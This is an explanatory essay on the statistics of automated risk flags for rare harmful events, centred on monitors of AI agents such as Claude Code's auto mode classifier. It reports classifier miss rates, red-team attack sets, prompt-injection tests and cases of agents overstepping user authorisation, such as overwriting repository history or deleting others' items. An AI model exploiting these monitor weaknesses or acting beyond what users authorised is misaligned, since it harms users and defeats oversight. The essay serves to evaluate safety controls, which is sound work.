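# Setting thresholds for automated risk flags when harmful events are rare and labels are unreliable

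## What a flag means when the event is rare

An automated risk flag is a yes-or-no output that marks a case as possibly harmful. AI developers use such flags on the commands a coding agent proposes, the messages users send, and the answers a model gives under test. The flag comes from either a classifier, which learns from examples to sort cases into two groups, or a grader, which is a language model that labels another model's output. Most classifiers and graders first give each case a score, then flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. The event is what the developer wants to catch, such as a destructive command, a planned attack or a deceptive answer. Such events are rare, and their rarity alone can make a flag that does very well in a test do badly in use.

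Developers use flags to decide whether to escalate a case and whether to release a model. An escalated case gets a check that takes more time or money, or a stronger response. For example, the system blocks a command, a reviewer opens a conversation, or the company calls the police. A false alarm can interrupt a job, waste part of a reviewer's afternoon, or send police to the home of someone who has done nothing. A miss lets a command wipe a database or an attack take place. To decide on a release, the developer runs flags over thousands of test outputs and judges the model by the total. A false alarm can hold back a sound model and send engineers looking for a defect that does not exist, while a miss ships a real defect to every user at once.

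OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 10,000, and in the conversations of about 0.07% of users active in a given week. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. These events are common by the standards of the field, and planned attacks are presumably much rarer.

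### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Each case either is an event or is not, and the flag either fires or does not. That makes four outcomes:

| | Flag fires | Flag does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | caught (true positive, TP) | missed (false negative, FN) |
| **Non-event** | false alarm (false positive, FP) | passed (true negative, TN) |

All the usual rates are ratios of these four counts.

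| Rate | Meaning | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all cases that are events | (TP + FN) / all | base rate |
| Sensitivity | share of events that the flag catches | TP / (TP + FN) | recall, true positive rate |
| Miss rate | share of events that the flag misses | FN / (TP + FN) | false negative rate |
| False-alarm rate | share of non-events on which the flag fires | FP / (FP + TN) | false positive rate |
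| Precision | share of flagged cases that are events | TP / (TP + FP) | positive predictive value |
| Accuracy | share of all cases that the flag gets right | (TP + TN) / all | |

Precision depends on the mix of events and non-events, while sensitivity and the false-alarm rate do not. Sensitivity is calculated only from events and the false-alarm rate only from non-events, but precision is calculated from all flagged cases, which can include both. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with twenty cases and a mediocre classifier that has a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. With ten events and ten non-events, the classifier flags ten cases and is right about six. With five events and fifteen non-events, it flags nine and is right about three. Precision drops from 60% to 33%, although sensitivity, false-alarm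 rate and accuracy stay the same. The class imbalance in the second set is mild, with three non-events for each event. In safety work, the imbalance is thousands of times larger.

All these rates are accurate only if the reference labels, the labels treated as true in the test, are correct, and often they are not. For example, the clinicians who rated model responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Wrong labels, or label noise, distort every measured rate, and when events are rare, a few of them can outnumber the real events.

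### Precision by Bayes' rule

Write π for prevalence, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Among *N* cases there are π*N* events, and the flag catches *s*π*N* of them. The other (1 − π)*N* cases are non-events, and the flag fires on *f*(1 − π)*N* of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

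Bayes' rule relates prevalence, the probability of an event before anyone has looked at the flag, to precision, the probability of the event once the flag has fired.

Take a flag with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which most developers would be pleased to have. On a balanced test set of 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events it catches 900 events and raises 10 false alarms, a precision of 98.9%. Here is the same flag on a million cases at three lower prevalences:

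| Prevalence | Events | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.9 (on average) | 0.1 (on average) | about 10,000 | 0.009% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because nearly all the cases in every row are non-events, while the number of real events shrinks. At 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who works through all 10,089 flags finds 90 events, about one for every 112 flags, and another ten events were not flagged. OpenAI compares its own monitoring to medical screening in a footnote, noting that for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

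The rule is easier to use in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of a non-event:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{s}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A flag multiplies the odds that a case is harmful by *s*/*f*, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. In the example that factor is 90, which is strong evidence, but it raises the odds from 1:9,999 to only about 1:111. For half of all flags to be real, *s*/*f* must be about 1/π, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and a sensitivity of 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in about 11,000 harmless cases.

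By the same formula, lowering the false-alarm rate can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity when events are rare. In the example, at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 8.3%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and finds that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a flag by its sensitivity and false-alarm rate while forgetting the prevalence.

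A flag with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. It narrows a million cases to about ten thousand and keeps 90% of the events, which is good enough if the next step is a quick automated check but unacceptable if the next step is a police referral. Suppose that a second check with the same two rates looks only at the flagged cases, and that its errors are independent of the first one's. The odds then grow by a further factor of 90 and precision rises to about 45%, while overall sensitivity falls to 81% because both checks now have to flag an event. Independence is doubtful, though, because two language models reading the same transcript may well wrongly flag the same innocent phrase. The second check then removes far fewer false alarms than this calculation predicts.

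### Accuracy, ROC curves and what to report instead

Accuracy is a poor measure of a flag when the event is rare. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the example flag has an accuracy of 99.0%, which is lower than the 99.99% achieved by a program that never flags anything.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The curve does not depend on prevalence, because sensitivity is calculated only among events and the false-alarm rate only among non-events. This makes it useful for comparing classifiers, but it also means that the area can be high even when events are so rare that the flag would produce more false alarms than reviewers could handle.

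Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms on platforms with young users. His test set held 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. On the English ones, accuracy ranged from 92% to 96% across six categories of harm, and the area under the ROC curve from 0.95 to 1.00. He then calculated cautious lower bounds on precision if only 1% of messages were harmful, using the unfavourable ends of his confidence intervals for sensitivity and false-alarm rate. These bounds ranged from 8% to 20%. Ordinary traffic might well produce fewer false alarms, because the harmless test messages were deliberately hard to classify (a bank's genuine fraud warning, banter between friends). However, a language model wrote every message, and the service caught noticeably fewer harmful ones when the text came from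 a model family that had supplied little of the test set. The study has a single author, and the company that paid for it describes it as independent. Despite accuracy as high as 96% on the test set, about nine flags in ten could still be wrong if only 1% of messages were harmful.

In the same test, the area under the curve for gambling harm was a perfect 1.000, yet the service's rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful English cases. The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank the cases, and does not depend on where the threshold is set.

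A constructed example shows how much a high area can hide. Suppose that the scores of events and of non-events each follow a bell curve, that the two curves have the same width, and that they stand far enough apart to give an area of 0.99. In a million cases with 100 events, the possible thresholds include these:

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Events caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
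| 1% | 83% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 58 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 33 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

A developer who can tolerate only a hundred false alarms will miss two of every three events. On an ordinary ROC plot, the last three rows of the table all fall within the leftmost thousandth of the horizontal axis, where readers can't see them. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially in the tails, so the table's figures don't predict how any actual classifier will perform, but they do show why developers need to measure the left edge of the ROC curve directly.

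One remedy is to plot precision against sensitivity at every threshold, which gives the precision-recall curve. Random guessing produces a flat line at the height of the prevalence, as Saito and Rehmsmeier point out: 0.5 on balanced data, about 0.09 with one event to ten non-events, and 0.0001 at 1 in 10,000. The curve therefore shows how often a reviewer will find a flag to be correct, but only at the prevalence in the test data, which seldom matches the prevalence in use. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) draws two quite different precision-recall curves from a single ROC curve, one for a ratio of 1 to 10 and one for 1 to 100. It recommends collecting enough events and non-events to measure sensitivity and false-alarm rate well, then calculating precision for whatever prevalence is of interest, because a test set with the real prevalence would contain almost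 no events when they are rare. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) likewise treats the change in the curve as predictable from the class ratio.

Bayes' rule can predict a flag's precision in use only if the error rates come from test cases that resemble the cases in use. OpenAI selects the conversations in its pre-release mental-health tests because they are likely to draw out bad responses, and it warns that the error rates on them do not represent production traffic. A false-alarm rate measured on such cases can't reliably predict the precision that moderators will see.

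Single-number summaries that include precision, such as the common F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity), also depend on prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses F1 to score monitors that see only the early steps of an AI agent's work and must predict whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. Its 1,000 trajectories come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, so a monitor that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The smallest general language model in the comparison scored 0.667 in all five domains, which strongly suggests that it flagged everything. It still scored well above three purpose-built guard models, whose averages were between 0.175 and 0.261. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.0002.

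It is tempting to conclude that the area under the precision-recall curve should replace the area under the ROC curve whenever events are rare, and a great many papers do conclude it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this is wrong, and their argument rests on an exact relation between the two areas. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen event, *f*(*t*) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at *t*, and *F*(*t*) the share of all cases that score above *t*. Then

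$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[f(t)], \qquad \text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{F(t)}\right]$$

The ROC area counts every false alarm equally. The precision-recall area divides by *F*(*t*), which is small when the threshold is high, so it gives most weight to harmless cases with very high scores. That weighting suits a small team that can look at only the top few cases, because errors there matter most. It is less suitable when a miss is catastrophic and a second look takes little effort, because events with low scores then matter more, and the precision-recall area gives them little weight however rare events are. McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which events are more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, selecting models by precision-recall area improved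 results for the first group and, in the more realistic version, worsened them for the second. On real data sets, the pattern was mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence and clearer where they did not.

The ROC area is still a poor description of a flag in use. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a person working through flags needs to know the precision, and McDermott and colleagues are right that averaging precision over all thresholds conveys it poorly. A deployed flag has one threshold, so an informative report gives sensitivity at a stated low false-alarm rate, from which readers can compute precision at any prevalence they assume. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares detectors of sabotage by AI agents in this way. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, it compares a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, with a separate language-model monitor.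 On the agent where the gap was widest, the probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the onset of sabotage than the monitor did. This comparison is useful, but the bell-curve table suggests that a 1% false-alarm rate is still far too lenient for events at 1 in 10,000, and the detectors may rank differently at 0.01%.

Imbalance can also cause problems during training. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that draw judgements out of a language model without human labels for the task. Researchers had mostly tried these methods on balanced data. The study used them to train models to pick out malicious computer scripts from collections that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, because almost all the real scripts a developer gathers will be safe. No technique performed reliably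 well across this test and two others that also used less tidy data.

### Calibration, and correcting a score for prevalence

Many flags come with a number that looks like a probability. The number is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about one in ten cases scored at 10% is an event. Calibration depends on prevalence, so a classifier calibrated on balanced data will give probabilities that are far too high in use, where events are rare.

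The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. A calibrated score *q* expresses two things multiplied together, the evidence in the case itself and the odds of an event in the data on which the classifier learned. If the events and the non-events each look the same as before, and only their proportions have changed, then the evidence stands and the old odds can make way for the new ones. With π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new, the corrected score *q*′ satisfies

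$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a classifier trained on balanced data gives a case a score of 0.9, the odds of an event are 9 to 1, based on prior odds of 1 to 1. Where only 1 case in 1,000 is an event, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. With the same correction, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 9%, and a score of 0.999 becomes 50%.

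*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the same correction in another form, which is to multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In log odds the correction is an addition, so, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, any error in the original score stays the same size in log odds, though it may grow or shrink as a probability. Near the top of the scale, where decisions about rare events are made, a small error in the raw score therefore becomes a large relative error in the risk. For example, if a classifier gives 0.90 where it should have given 0.95, correction to a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 turns those scores into 0.9% and 1.9%, so the estimated risk is about half what it should be.

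The correction does not change the order of the cases, so it cannot make a classifier better at telling events from non-events, and a developer could get the same flags by moving the threshold on the raw score. It also does not help if the events themselves have changed, as they will when people learn which wordings trigger the flag. Sensitivity will then have changed too, and the developer needs a new test to measure by how much. A grader that writes "90% likely" presents a different problem, because nobody knows what prevalence that figure is based on. The developer then needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that humans have labelled, to find out how often the cases the grader rates at 90% are events.

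All of this requires an estimate of how common events are where the flag is used. That is hard to get, because the obvious way to measure it is to count flags, and most flags can be false alarms when events are rare. In the running example, the flag fires on 1.009% of cases when only 0.01% are events, so treating the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it about a hundredfold. OpenAI says of its own prevalence estimates that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that the estimates may change materially.

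### Repeated checks and clean samples

So far each case has had one check. An agent at work on a long task may pass through hundreds, one for each action, and a single false alarm may be enough to stop it. If each check on harmless work has a false-alarm rate *f*, and the checks are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

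$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If the false-alarm rate per check, *f*, is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is about 10% over ten checks, 50% over 69 and 63% over a hundred. To keep that chance to 5% over a hundred checks, *f* has to be about 0.05%. These figures assume that false alarms are independent. If some oddity of one project sets off the flag repeatedly, the false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks, but the average number per task over *n* checks is still *nf*.

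The same expression governs release tests, with the rate of events in place of the false-alarm rate. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its outputs, a test of *n* independent outputs contains no misbehaviour at all with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A developer who sees a clean test can ask how large *p* could be before a clean result would have been a surprise. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this comes to

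$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When an event has not occurred in *n* samples, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Estimating the reciprocal of a binomial proportion* (2020) traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. It also notes that the textbook interval based on the normal distribution fails here because both its ends are zero, as though the test had proved the event impossible. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than thirty, to remember when reading a report of an operation with no complications.

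Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. By the rule, a model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still have a rate of harmful answers near 0.6% on prompts of that kind. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Kaur also compares a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely from the worse model as from the better one, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Kaur still considers 520 prompts plenty for harms that occur in 1% of outputs.

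A test's sampling has to match the claim it is used to support. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies repeated sampling of the same query and finds some queries that produce a harmful output only after 10,000 samples or more. A test that draws one answer per query has little chance of catching those outputs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report outcomes at or near zero and finds that their denominators count different things. In one selected result, the denominator is the number of repeated runs of a single task, and in another it is the number of tasks, each attempted thirty times. Neither can be put directly into a formula for independent samples. Some results are reported as "0%" with no denominator, so a reader can't tell whether there were no events or a small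 rate was rounded down. The denominator matters because zero events in 30 independent samples bounds the rate at about 10%, while zero in 30,000 bounds it at 0.01%.

The rule applies to false alarms too. In three of the six categories, Tuzhykov saw no false alarms on English text, so measured precision was 100%. But each of those categories had just over a hundred harmless English cases, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%, which would lower precision to 20% at 1% prevalence. The example flag needed a false-alarm rate of 0.009% for half its flags to be real at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. To support that figure at 95% confidence, a developer would have to run the flag on about 33,000 correctly labeled harmless cases without a false alarm.

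## Blocking coding-agent actions: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user for permission first. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The harmful event is a potentially damaging action that the user did not authorise, such as deleting branches from a shared code repository after a vague request to tidy up. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. The documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Published miss rates for auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests used very different dangerous actions.

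### From allow rules to handover

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts with allow rules. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review through version control. Users can add their own rules, but auto mode suspends any it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run. All other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, go to the classifier.

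The classifier's first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, a second stage rereads the same material, reasons step by step, and either confirms the block or clears the action. Neither stage outputs a score, so Anthropic sets the threshold through the wording of the instruction.

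When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, and the session continues. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to the user, or ends the process if the agent is running without an interface. A limit is necessary because the classifier could make a mistake on each new attempt. With a miss rate of 17%, an agent that made three independent attempts at something dangerous would get at least one past the classifier 43% of the time. Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure is probably lower.

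The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's prose or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the output because it may contain planted instructions. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user authorised while trying to finish the task. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks one, the classifier can't check whose job it is.

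### What the March 2026 figures can support

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the error rates after each stage:

| Test set | Rate | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | false-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside (exfiltration) | miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

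The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so adding it lowers the false-alarm rate and raises the miss rate. By these figures, the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms it received and about 11% of the real overeager actions it received. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a first-stage flag multiplies the odds of danger by 11, and confirmation by the second stage multiplies them by a further 19, for a combined factor of a little over 200. This calculation doesn't assume that the two stages are independent, because Anthropic measured them together.

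A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first-stage miss rate of 6.6% works out to 3.4 misses, so the figures may be averages over several runs. Averaging would reduce the effect of the classifier's inconsistency between runs, but the sample would still be only 52 actions.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, and there are two reasons to suspect that the true miss rate is higher than 17%. First, the set includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that were flagged afterwards. It omits actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Second, Anthropic used the set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should receive, so a fresh set of 52 actions would be a fairer test.

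The 1,000 synthetic attempts give a much narrower interval, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but they are generated examples of one kind of harm. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the repository's history. Consent is not in question when an agent sends credentials to an unknown server, which probably explains part of the gap between 5.7% and 17%.

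Anthropic does not report how common dangerous actions are among the calls that the classifier checks, so any figure for precision rests on an assumption. Here are the results for 100,000 checked calls at three assumed prevalences:

| Assumed prevalence | Events | Blocked | Missed | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
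| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 | 2% |

The uncertainty in the miss rate has little effect on precision. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, precision is 19% with a 9% miss rate and 15% with a 30% miss rate. The uncertainty matters a great deal for safety, though, because at those rates 9 and 30 of every 100 dangerous actions, respectively, would get through.

The false-alarm rate rests on far more data, about 40 blocks in 10,000 calls, but its meaning depends on how those calls were labelled, which Anthropic does not explain. If Anthropic counted every call as harmless, then 0.4% is the share of calls that the classifier blocked, and some of those blocks were correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten events and the classifier would have blocked about eight of them. Only 32 of the 40 blocks would then be false, and precision would be about 21% instead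 of 17%. Under the same assumption, prevalence can't be much above 1 in 200, because a classifier that blocks 83% of events would have made more than 40 blocks if the sample had contained many more than 48 events. If instead somebody labelled the blocked calls by hand, they had to decide whether the user had consented, which is the question that the classifier most often gets wrong.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the calls it checks is higher than 0.4%. The calls came from Anthropic's staff, whose habits may differ from those of other users.

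### Why a cheap false alarm allows a stricter threshold

At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per check, a session with 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. If a false block ended the session, long tasks would often be cut short. Anthropic makes the same point, and says that a false block usually leads to a single retry because the agent finds another route.

The effect on the threshold is easy to work out. Let *c* be the cost of blocking a harmless action and *L* the loss from letting a dangerous one run. If an action has probability *p* of being dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

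$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

Suppose a dangerous action destroys four hours of work. If a false block requires only a one-minute retry, blocking saves time on average when the action has more than a 0.4% chance of being dangerous. If a false block kills a session and wastes two hours, that chance must be above 33%. Auto mode's precision of 17%, at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, is well above the first threshold but below the second. When false blocks waste little time, the threshold can therefore be stricter, blocking actions at a lower probability of harm.

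The same rule determines when the second stage is worth having. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the second stage clears about ten dangerous actions and 8,100 harmless ones per 100,000 calls, so each cleared action has about a 0.13% chance of being dangerous. That is below the 0.4% break-even point for a four-hour loss, so clearing them is right in that case. If a dangerous action would lose more than about thirteen hours, as losing a production database surely would, blocking everything the first stage flags starts to look better. The true break-even point is higher than thirteen hours, because blocking every flag would cause about 17 false blocks in 200 calls. That is close to the twenty at which Claude Code stops the agent, so each false block would waste more than a minute.

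A single threshold for every kind of action is therefore a compromise. Anthropic has ruled out automatic approval for some of the worst actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August announcement, says that the classifier should never approve exfiltration, and that a user who wants it has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. According to the documentation, no mode automatically approves a recognised command to delete certain critical folders, although users can switch off the resulting prompt in the mode that skips all permission checks.

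False blocks also tend to cluster, because an agent that retries a harmless command in slightly different words may well be blocked three times for the same reason. Three false alarms in a row can therefore be far more likely than the 0.4% rate would imply if they were independent. A user at the keyboard can resolve this in seconds, but an unattended job ends, so the same false-alarm rate is more disruptive for unattended jobs.

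### The human baseline

How good auto mode needs to be depends on how well users review the permission prompts it replaces. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's March post and 97% according to the August one. Anthropic reported in May that users pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. A high approval rate does not itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

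A better test is to plant dangerous commands and count how many people stop. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

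| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Adding their judgement to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' own block rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat.

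No plausible flaw in the study could explain a gap this large, but the 13.6% may not apply to developers at work, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If there were only a few, the 89% is less reliable than an estimate from 1,053 trials would normally be. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't test ambiguous cases, where the user knows what they meant but the classifier has to infer it.

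Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment, and a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough comparison. Real users reject 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about as often, a human rejection multiplied the odds that a command was dangerous by about 4.5. With the March false-alarm rate, a block by auto mode multiplies those odds by more than 200. These rates come from different people and different commands, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful, but it suggests that auto mode's higher score doesn't come only from blocking more.

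Anthropic said in March that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The August study provides little evidence about such people, because it averaged over testers, most of whom were evidently not checking carefully.

### Attack sets and flagged sessions

The August announcement also reports tests by two outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over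 both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The pooled 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the unseen attacks alone are better evidence. If the miss rate on those also started at 12%, the two changes would bring it to nearly 8%, which is still a clear improvement. But Anthropic doesn't give false-alarm rates from before and after. A developer can always reduce misses by blocking more, and without those rates outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from better distinguishing harmful actions from safe ones. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted and that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

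Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a web page or file try to redirect the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Applying the rule of three to the 72 scenarios puts the success rate below about 4%. Applying it to all 720 attempts would lower that bound to about 0.4%, but would treat ten runs of one scenario as ten independent attacks. The result also provides very little evidence about the classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no permission checks, a rate at which 720 attempts would be expected to produce less than one success.

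Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

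These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. If 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though more auto mode sessions contain serious harm. Comparing harm in the two modes would require the number of sessions in each and the share that the pipeline flagged, and Anthropic reports neither.

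Users also don't choose their mode at random. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. There is also a bias in the other direction. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto mode session may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. It isn't clear which effect is larger, but assigning willing users to a mode at random and grading a sample of all their sessions would settle the question.

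Gusto also found that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a denial by auto mode. False alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, 10% of sessions with about 26 checked calls each would contain at least one false block. Both August articles treat the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful, but it doesn't measure precision. Gusto would have to review a sample of the blocks to find out how many were right.

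### Miss rates on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result, from an independent test of whether the classifier can tell what a user has authorised. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. For each request, fixed rules based on ownership, ticket number and environment determined which items the agent could touch, and very similar items nearby were off limits.

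The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unsafe, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). The rate is this high partly because the allow rules let the agent edit files inside the project without a check by the classifier, and 51 of the unsafe actions were such edits. The test projects kept their operational records in ordinary files, so an edit could have the same effect as a command. Most of these edits came from the file-clearing job, which accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without that job, the miss rate is 64%.

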